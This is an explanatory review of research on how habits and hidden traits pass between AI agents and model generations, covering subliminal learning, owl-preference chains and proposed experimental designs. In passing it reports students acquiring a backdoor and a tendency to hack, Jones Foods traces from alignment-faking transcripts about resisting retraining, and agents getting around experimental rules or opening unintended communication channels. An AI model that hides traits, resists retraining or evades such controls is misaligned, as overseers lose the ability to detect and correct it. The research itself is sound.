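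Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was too strong. Nief's team had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher instructed to love cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, however, training all the weights also produced a strong preference.

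A more restricted student picks up more of the teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with plenty of freedom can memorise individual lists, whereas a restricted one has to find a simple change that makes all of them more likely, such as a liking for cats. Repeating 10,000 lists up to forty times strengthened the preference in high-rank students much less than adding new lists did. The same training text can therefore be nearly harmless in one training run and pass on a strong preference in another.

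Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which has held up better, is that a student's new preference may appear only when its context includes the instruction that was there during training, even if that instruction is unrelated to animals. The table gives the share of answers naming a wolf for students with a rank of 8.

| Instruction during training | Tested as "You are Qwen" | Tested as "You are ChatGPT" | Tested with no instruction |
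|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 20.8% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |
| None | 1.6% | 18.0% | 19.9% |

Each student named wolves most often under the instruction it had trained with. "You are ChatGPT" also seems to make students name wolves slightly more often, even if they never trained with it. A baseline rate therefore has to come from copies with the same instructions as the agents under study.

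Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that traits more complex than a favourite animal can also pass subliminally. The student models became better at counting letters, and acquired a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) and a tendency to hack in a simulated task. These effects depended heavily on the precise set-up.

The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student whose teacher has one favourite colour may come to favour a related colour, which a test for the original colour alone can miss. If the company trained a new model on the kettle agents' output, it should check the model's output for teapots as well.

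### Chains of successors

A tradition needs more than one step from teacher to student. Before the work on subliminal learning, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* had followed agents over several generations, although it studied whether skills improve, not whether habits persist. In its simplest task, an agent guessed at a hidden sequence of digits and gained or lost a point for each guess.

In one version, the weights stayed fixed and agents learned only through their short-term memory. Each generation could watch the best agent of the previous one. The chance of seeing it fell from 100% in the first trial to zero in the last, so every agent ended up acting alone and could then serve as a demonstrator for the next generation. In the other version, each generation started with random weights and went through a full training run, seeing its predecessor less and less until it no longer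 saw it at all.

Skill accumulated in both versions. In the digit task, agents that learned through their weights did better after one handover than a single agent that trained for the length of five generations. In the version with fixed weights, agents that had first practised with a very accurate expert accumulated less skill, apparently because they had learned to depend on copying others instead of exploring.

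Part of the advantage probably came from starting each generation without the early habits that an agent can get stuck in when it trains for a long time. A lone agent without predecessors also improved when the researchers reset part of its network, though combining resets with predecessors worked best. The researchers also picked the demonstrator from each generation, which gave the next one a better example than it might have chosen for itself. Because the task had a correct sequence, two separate chains would have become more alike without any contact, like the groups that pooled data on a message board.

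Later experiments followed arbitrary traits through chains of language models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a first model a persona or a belief and trained each later model on its predecessor's outputs. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually faded or stayed the same. It grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same weights to prefer the model's own outputs. When they started again from the original weights each time, the growth disappeared.

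Vo and colleagues ran the numbers experiment for ten generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it write number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy then wrote the lists used to train the next. Only the first model's fine-tuning data contained the word "owl", so this is a true transmission chain.

When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first teacher always did. Across three separate chains, the teacher's students mentioned owls 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation still did so 21.1% of the time. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of its predecessor's rate on average. If that continued, the rate would fall to about 7% after ten more generations, but the losses were getting smaller, and Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the preference would eventually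 vanish.

The researchers chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the first model's answers passed the filter, so these figures describe chains that worked well. Another first model, which preferred owls just as strongly, answered mostly in words. The filter removed nearly everything it wrote, and its chain ended.

As in Nief's experiments, the preference depended on an unrelated instruction. Without this default instruction, none of the tenth-generation models mentioned an owl in 180 answers. But their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the first models' on every question. When Vo and colleagues added that shift to an untrained model, it mentioned owls about 19% of the time, even without the instruction. Testing fresh copies only by what they write can therefore miss a trait that is still there.

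### Jones Foods

Anthropic has documented a case outside the laboratory. In December 2024 it took part in a study that placed a model in scenarios where its developers were about to retrain it against its values. Some of the scenarios involved Jones Foods, an invented chicken producer that supposedly had a say in the training. The researchers published the model's responses. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in 2025, describes how an early version sometimes referred to Jones Foods as though it were real. Once, in reply to "How are you?", it reasoned about its supposed goal of protecting the company's interests.

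Anthropic attributes this behaviour to about 150,000 of the published transcripts, which had ended up in the new model's pre-training data without the instructions that explained the fictional scenario. The evidence is good, although Anthropic does not report retraining the model without the transcripts. Jones Foods is a distinctive invented name, and the references appeared mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' unusual format or raised animal welfare. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that the transcripts had not influenced, also provides a comparison. Anthropic trained Opus 4 to answer the study's prompts as Sonnet 3.7 did, which removed most of the behaviour.

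It is less clear that one model got the habit from another. People invented Jones Foods and put it into the first model's instructions, and that model repeated it in its reasoning. Opus 4 picked up the name from the transcripts, but a human-written article with the same details might have had the same effect. Anthropic ran several small experiments and thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts changed Opus 4's behaviour more broadly.

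Nobody wrote the goblins into the model's instructions, so they are a better example of a habit that began in a model. They are a weaker example of a habit that passed through text, because the reward for the Nerdy personality may have been enough to sustain it. OpenAI later removed that reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. If its next models rarely mention goblins, that will not show which change was responsible.

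### Inheritance or learning?

Researchers in this field use terms from both biological inheritance and culture. Conmy writes about "hereditary traits" and Vo and colleagues refer to "lineages", while *Artificial Generational Intelligence* describes its agents as accumulating culture, even when each generation learned through changes to its weights.

The case for inheritance is that a new agent has the habit before its first task, as does every other copy of its model. It had no chance to watch or ignore its predecessor, because developers chose the training text, much as a breeder chooses which animals will mate. Subliminal learning makes this case much stronger. A student model that comes to prefer owls has never seen its teacher express that preference, so it had no behaviour to imitate. The preference also passes well only between models with a common base, which looks more like kinship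 than teaching.

On the other side, a successor receives only its predecessor's products, not its weights, and learning from another's products is social learning under the definition that Nightingale and colleagues use. The change to the successor's weights is little evidence against social learning, because learning physically changes animals too. Memorising an adult's song changes a young songbird's brain, but this does not make the song genetic. A model can also acquire habits from an unrelated model's text, as great tits raised by blue tits acquired some of the blue tits' habits.

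The disagreement narrows when we consider what the developers passed on. If they continue training the old model's weights, the new model fully inherits its habits and can keep them without being trained on any of its predecessor's text. If they start from other weights and the habit was visible in the text, as Jones Foods was, "learning" seems the better word. Subliminal learning fits neither description well, because the preference passes through a model's outputs but depends on the two models having related weights.

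Whether training is called inheritance or learning affects what counts as evidence of a tradition. Suppose a fresh copy of a company's new model writes "the kettle is on" before it has read anything from another agent. On the inheritance view, this is evidence against a tradition among the new agents, because their shared training explains the phrase. On the learning view, it may be a sign that the tradition has reached a new generation. On either view, a thousand agents that run on the new model and use the phrase count as one case of transmission, because they all come from a single training run.

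Whether a habit is visible in the training data also affects how a developer could stop it from spreading. A developer can filter out mentions of goblins because the word appears in the text. A filter for owls would not have removed the hidden trait from Vo and colleagues' number lists, so a developer worried about hidden traits would have to exclude everything the earlier model wrote or train a model with a different base.

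### Separating transmission from common data

Two models may share a habit because both learned it from the same human writing. The most direct test is to remove the suspected source and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with writing about AI, most of it presumably by people. They pre-trained one model of 6.9 billion weights on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They then gave both models situations in which an AI could either behave well or pursue its own interests. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time.

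The same design would work for an earlier model's outputs, but it may not isolate the effect of the subject. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pre-training text, and those documents presumably covered many other subjects. Training another model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed would show whether the subject mattered. Each model also took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, so few outsiders could afford the test. Adding the suspected text near the end of training is cheaper. When Tice and colleagues added invented stories about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of training, they got most of the benefit of adding them throughout.

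Later training can change the result too. Another of their models, trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI, at first chose the bad option more often than the ordinary model (51% against 45%), but chose it less often after both went through the same post-training. An investigator who wants to explain a habit in a finished model therefore has to put each comparison model through post-training as well.

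Changing the base model helps to identify how a habit is passed on. The company could train students from several base models on the kettle agents' messages, and train others on similar messages without the phrase. If every student that saw the phrase starts to use it, they probably learned it from the wording. If only students with the old model's base pick up a habit that never appears in the messages, hidden statistical traces are a more likely explanation. If students use the phrase whether or not their training messages contained it, they did not need the old agents to acquire it.

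Planting a marked variant largely rules out common human sources. The company could draw up a thousand phrases that its models use equally rarely, choose one at random, and have its agents use it in messages that later go into the training data. If the next model strongly favours one of the thousand, the chance of it being the planted one by luck is only 0.1%. Researchers can also mark ordinary text. Vo and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Sander's team, which watermarked a model's output by slightly changing how often it chose certain words. A student model fine-tuned on that output kept a faint version of the watermark, which was too weak for a standard detector to find but showed up clearly in a test built for the purpose.

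Anthropic now adds machine-readable "canary strings" to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can find those transcripts and exclude them from training data. If a later model can complete one of these random strings, it has almost certainly trained on text containing it. But a string or a watermark only shows that the model trained on the text, and a habit found in both the text and the model could still have come from somewhere else.

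An outsider who cannot train or plant anything can compare models from before and after a behaviour became public, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. But a new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so the comparison needs a second behaviour that never became public. Suppose the company publishes messages containing "the kettle is on" but keeps its experiments with "the pot is on" private, and that models trained earlier use each phrase in 1% of long tests. If a later model uses the kettle phrase in 6% and the pot phrase in 4%, newer models evidently use more kitchen metaphors in general, and publication can account for only about two of the five extra percentage points.

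## How the cases compare, and a test that combines their methods

Researchers have tested some rival explanations for shared habits much more thoroughly than others. In the table below, "tested" means a comparison or record could have shown the explanation to be right, whether or not it did. "Partly" means the check was indirect or left out something important. For animals, "shared training" means genes and "shared circumstances" means habitat. For habits passed on through a model's weights, "shared training" means the original base model, or human writing that both generations learned from. The last column shows whether researchers followed the behaviour after the individuals that started it were gone.

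| Case | Shared training | Shared circumstances | Independent invention | Human direction | Persistence under turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee customs | partly | partly | partly | not relevant | partly |
| Lobtail feeding in humpback whales | partly | partly | tested | not relevant | partly |
| Sponging in dolphins | partly | partly | tested | not relevant | partly |
| Sliding door, great tits | tested | tested | tested | tested | partly |
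| Upward swimming, guppies | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Following an expert, DeepMind's agents | tested | tested | tested | tested | untested |
| Pooling data on a message board | tested | tested | tested | tested | untested |
| Copying skill files | tested | tested | tested | tested | untested |
| Letters in the naming game | partly | tested | tested | tested | untested |
| Words for featureless objects | tested | tested | tested | tested | untested |
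| Wording on the German wikis | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| OpenAI's July message board | untested | untested | untested | partly | untested |
| Expressions in Emergence's towns | untested | partly | partly | tested | untested |
| Names on Moltbook | untested | untested | partly | partly | partly |
| Liking for owls over ten model generations | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
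| Jones Foods in Claude Opus 4 | partly | partly | partly | tested | partly |

Only the guppy and owl studies, both laboratory experiments, have "tested" in every column. Researchers disagree about whether a preference that passes through a model's weights, as in the owl study, counts as learned. None of the studies ran the full set of tests on a habit that agents picked up by reading one another's messages.

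Nearly all the AI experiments compare agents that can read one another's output with agents that can't, but they don't replace the agents and watch what the newcomers do. This gap is strange because a researcher can replace an agent in seconds, while a whale biologist has to wait decades for a new generation.

Agents outside the laboratory came and went quickly, but nobody controlled what they read or which tasks they had. Even there, behaviours may not have outlasted the agents that started them. De Marzo and colleagues emphasise that the population on the German wikis turned over completely, but agents usually stopped writing on a page so soon that those that had set its wording were probably still running.

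Persistence alone also does little to show that a behaviour is socially transmitted. According to Whiten and Rutz, archaeologists have found that chimpanzees were cracking nuts with stone hammers more than 4,000 years ago. The habit has outlasted the chimpanzees that started it, but a genetically inherited habit would have done so too.

Animal researchers have also tried a much wider range of experiments than AI researchers have. Whiten and Rutz cite two reviews that found 57 diffusion experiments, 18 of them in the wild. They sort such experiments by design (open group, replacement or chain) and by the controls used. Published studies had covered 15 of the 21 possible combinations. Most of the AI experiments in the table let a fixed group of agents interact, so they cover only the open-group design.

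### What AI researchers can and can't do

Unlike a biologist studying whales, an AI researcher can save an agent's state, start a hundred copies from it, and show half of them a message containing "the kettle is on". The copies are identical until that half reads it, so any difference between the halves, beyond chance, comes from the message.

Researchers can also rerun the history of a group of AI agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a study in which pricing algorithms went through the same simulated market 1,000 times with identical settings. The prices they settled on varied from run to run, depending on how the algorithms had interacted. Researchers can't rerun the history of the chimpanzees at Gombe, so nobody knows whether they would take up nut-cracking if it were repeated.

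But agents bring strong habits from training. A great tit has presumably never seen a sliding door, whereas a language model has read a great deal about kettles, tests and how programmers talk. Models also differ in how readily they form shared names. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models learn and coin Korean words, groups of four agents talked and then reported what they called something. The researchers counted a name as shared if at least two agents gave it. Groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3 Flash always formed a shared name, those on Solar Pro 4 did so 79% of the time, and those on various open-weight models did so between 0% and 60% of the time. Some of the weaker models' shared names were descriptive phrases, which two agents might well produce without learning from each other.

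Secrecy also makes traditions harder to detect among AI agents, because outsiders can't sample a developer's training data the way biologists can sample a dolphin's DNA.

It can also be unclear what counts as one individual. Suppose the company copies one agent's notes into ten new agents, and all ten write "the kettle is on". Counting them as ten learners would exaggerate the evidence, because the company did the copying. The best rule probably depends on the question. For a baseline rate, an agent counts as naive if nothing in its context could have taught it the phrase, whatever its name or age. For turnover, an agent that inherits its predecessor's notes does not count as a newcomer.

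### A test in six steps

Several published proposals cover parts of what a full test would need. *In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes three tests for norms: whether behaviour becomes more uniform, whether the uniformity disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish one another, and whether repeated runs settle on different behaviours. A tradition can spread without rewards or punishments, as when one chimpanzee copies another's habit of wearing grass in its ear. To detect traditions, the second test should instead stop agents from reading one another.

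Ferrarotti and colleagues call for causal inference methods that account for agents affecting one another, whereas ordinary methods assume they do not. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose artificial societies with adjustable rules and communication channels, so that researchers can isolate the cause of a behaviour. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication evolves in agent populations, which might suit such experiments.

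The methods from the animal and AI cases can be combined in the following order:

| Step | What it rules out | What would count against a tradition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure baseline rates in isolated agents | Independent invention | Isolated agents show the behaviour as often as the group does |
| 2. Seed equivalent variants in separate groups, chosen at random | Shared circumstances | Groups end up with the same variant whichever one the researchers seeded |
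| 3. Put agents running on different models into each group | Shared training | Agents follow their model's preference in every group |
| 4. Log what each agent reads, and run NBDA with competing networks | Human direction and other hidden sources | Adoption follows shared files or instructions instead of peers' messages |
| 5. Replace every member | Habit among the founders | Newcomers return to the baseline rate |
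| 6. Erase the shared record | Repeated learning from one old text | The behaviour disappears with the founders' messages, or survives when there is nothing left to read |

In step 1, the isolated agents need the same instructions, tools and task length as the group, and some should first read both variants. For practices, such as testing code before changing it, researchers should count what agents do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that agents may apologise and promise to change but carry on as before.

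Step 2 works only if the groups are separate. Lee and colleagues point out that agents may use their autonomy to get around the rules of an experiment. OpenAI's agents similarly found a way to communicate that the company had not intended. Researchers could plant a different random string in each group's messages and search the other groups for it. If a string turns up in another group, the groups have been in contact.

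### Crossing model with group

Suppose agents can announce a long test with "the kettle is on" (variant X) or "the pot is on" (variant Y). The company tests two models, M and N, first alone and then in groups that each contain agents running on both. It seeds half of the groups with X and half with Y. These invented figures show how often the agents write X:

| Setting | Model M | Model N | Difference between models |
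|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Groups seeded with X | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Groups seeded with Y | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Difference between the two kinds of group | 75 points | 65 points | |

Moving an agent from a Y group to an X group raises its use of X by 75 points if it runs on M and by 65 if it runs on N. Within the same kind of group, switching models changes the use of X by only 5 or 15 points, so the group matters much more than the model. Training still has some influence, since N uses X more often than M in every setting.

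If shared training were the whole explanation, M would stay near 20% and N near 60% in both kinds of group. If the groups' tasks favoured X, both models would use X more than they do alone, even in groups seeded with Y.

The example also shows that giving each group its own model can be misleading. Suppose the company put M only in X groups and N only in Y groups, and the agents behaved as in the table. M would use X 85% of the time and N 25%. An observer might conclude that M has the stronger preference for X, although M uses it only a third as often as N when alone. If the company swapped the models, the figures would be 10% for M and 90% for N. The observer would then correctly conclude that N has the stronger preference, but would greatly overestimate how much of the gap comes from training.

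Emergence's simulated towns have this weakness. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an earlier Emergence experiment with the same kind of design, in which four worlds each ran on a different model and a fifth ran on a mix. The world running on Grok 4.1 Fast lost all ten agents within four days. In the later experiment, the town running on Grok 4.3 also collapsed, on the fourth day. The similarity suggests that the cause lies in the models, though two cases are limited evidence.

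Mixing models in a group does not guarantee that they influence one another. Tan and colleagues found that copies of different models tended to gather on different pages, so the company should check that M and N agents read the same messages. Some models may also introduce most of the new terms. In *KoAGE*'s mixed groups, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names that became shared. Speaking first does not explain this, since the agent that proposed the name spoke first in only eight sessions. The company should therefore seed each variant through M in some groups and through N in others. Otherwise it might credit a variant with success that came from the model that introduced it.

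### Why groups count, and messages don't

Suppose the company seeds one group of twenty agents with X and another with Y, collects 5,000 messages from each group, and finds that nearly all of them match the seed. This is much weaker evidence that seeding works than 10,000 independent observations would be, because the agents in a group read one another, so one early accident could have shaped all 5,000 of the group's messages. If one group was going to favour X and the other Y anyway, the company had a 50% chance of seeding them to match.

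More groups make this coincidence less likely. With *k* groups for each variant, there are (2*k*)!/(*k*!)² ways to choose which groups get X. If half the groups would have favoured X whatever the company did, only one of those gives a perfect match.

| Groups per variant | Chance of a perfect match by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

As with the great tits, adding individuals to each group or collecting more messages does not make the coincidence less likely. More agents do help to measure how often a group uses a phrase, but correlation between their choices limits the gain. If the choices of any two agents in a group have a correlation of ρ, *n* agents provide about as much information as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty agents provide about as much information as two independent ones. Running each agent for longer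 does not solve the problem either, because its later messages depend on what it has already read and written.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* gives the example of a survey of sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages, which shows why researchers need to study many groups. Almost everyone in a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. Interviews with thousands of farmers in a single village would have revealed the agreement, but not that a similar village could settle on different terms.

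The groups should also be the same size. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, points out that size alone can reverse the outcome of a naming game. The experiment need not be large by current standards. Ten groups of twenty, with every member replaced once, would require 400 agents, about a third of the number that used OpenAI's July message board.

### Tracing, replacing and erasing

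Seeding shows that the company's planted material made the groups differ, but not whether agents copied the phrase itself or only a chatty style that makes the phrase likely. Step 4 should therefore use two networks, one connecting agents that read messages containing the phrase and the other connecting agents that read other messages by the same authors. If the second network predicts adoption of the phrase just as well, the style alone may explain it.

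The company should also add networks for shared files, tools and human instructions, and remove the instructed agent early.

Step 5 is a demanding test, even when the group effect is as large as in the worked example. Suppose the groups now contain only M agents, which write X 85% of the time after reading only X and 10% after reading only Y, and their use of X rises linearly between these extremes with its share of what they read. If each new set of agents reads only what the previous set wrote, every complete replacement multiplies the difference between the groups by 0.75. The difference falls from 75 points after the first replacement to 56 after the second, 24 after the fifth and 6 after the tenth.

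Researchers should therefore report how quickly the difference shrinks, as well as whether it survives one replacement. If it shrinks more slowly than this calculation predicts, agents may be disproportionately likely to follow the majority. There is no obvious point at which a fading habit stops being a tradition, but a habit that halves with every replacement is a weaker candidate than one that hardly changes.

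The company should erase the record in two stages. After replacing every member, it first deletes everything the founders wrote and brings in another set of newcomers, who can learn the phrase only from the earlier newcomers. If use of the phrase then drops to the baseline rate, the earlier newcomers had probably learned it directly from the founders' text. One could still call that a tradition, since people also pick up habits from old books, but the earlier newcomers would have done little to pass it on.

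The company then deletes all remaining messages, notes and tools, and starts fresh copies. These copies should use the phrase no more often than isolated agents do. If they use it more, either the deletion missed something, such as a line in the instructions, or the company has since trained the model on the group's messages.

### When only logs exist

Outsiders can seldom run such an experiment, and even the company may want to explain a habit after the original agents are gone. What the company can learn from logs then depends mainly on whether the logs record what agents read as well as what they wrote.

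Logs of what agents read are especially useful for showing that agents did not learn from one another. If fifteen of twenty agents used "the kettle is on" before any message containing it entered their context, they can't have copied it from their peers. The other five might have used it even without seeing such a message, so researchers would still need a baseline rate and a comparison with similar agents that had not opened the message.

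Accidents can sometimes take the place of experiments, as when a server fails or a moderator deletes a page for reasons unrelated to its wording. De Marzo and colleagues report that 292 of 4,024 pages had been deleted and not recreated by the time the agents stopped editing the German wikis. Pages that agents recreated could be more useful. If agents that had never seen the old version of a page still chose the same form as before, "R4" or "#4", that would suggest that the task or the model explains the choice, because the old text was no longer there to copy. If the new pages matched the old ones no more often than chance, copying would better explain the agreement within each page.

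Ferrarotti and colleagues suggest measuring influence with information theory. Transfer entropy, for example, measures how much agent A's past messages help predict agent B's next message, beyond what B's own past messages predict. But A's messages will also help predict B's, even without any influence, if a scheduler gives B the same tasks an hour after A. *In Search of Machine Normativity* therefore distinguishes statistical dependence, which researchers can observe, from the causal flow of information, which they can measure only by intervening.

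Finding no learning in logs is not conclusive either. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports a study that found agents on Moltbook never learn from each other, despite millions of posts and comments. But Baronchelli and his colleagues found that accounts there were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it. Both findings could be correct, because a few names could spread without noticeably changing how agents write overall.

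Anyone with both the logs and the original model can run a stronger test. *In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes reconstructing a deployed system at a given moment and replaying it with some of the channels between agents cut. The company could restore a kettle agent's context from just before it first used the phrase and run its next step 1,000 times, then repeat the runs with every earlier "the kettle is on" replaced by "starting a long test". If the agent wrote the phrase in 400 of the first set of runs and 10 of the second, having read the phrase would account for nearly all of the agent's use of it at that moment.

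Replaying a single step does not show what the whole group would have done. To find that out, the company would have to rerun the group many times, because small chance differences can make each rerun turn out differently. It would also need the exact version of the model, since a newer one may have been trained on the group's messages.
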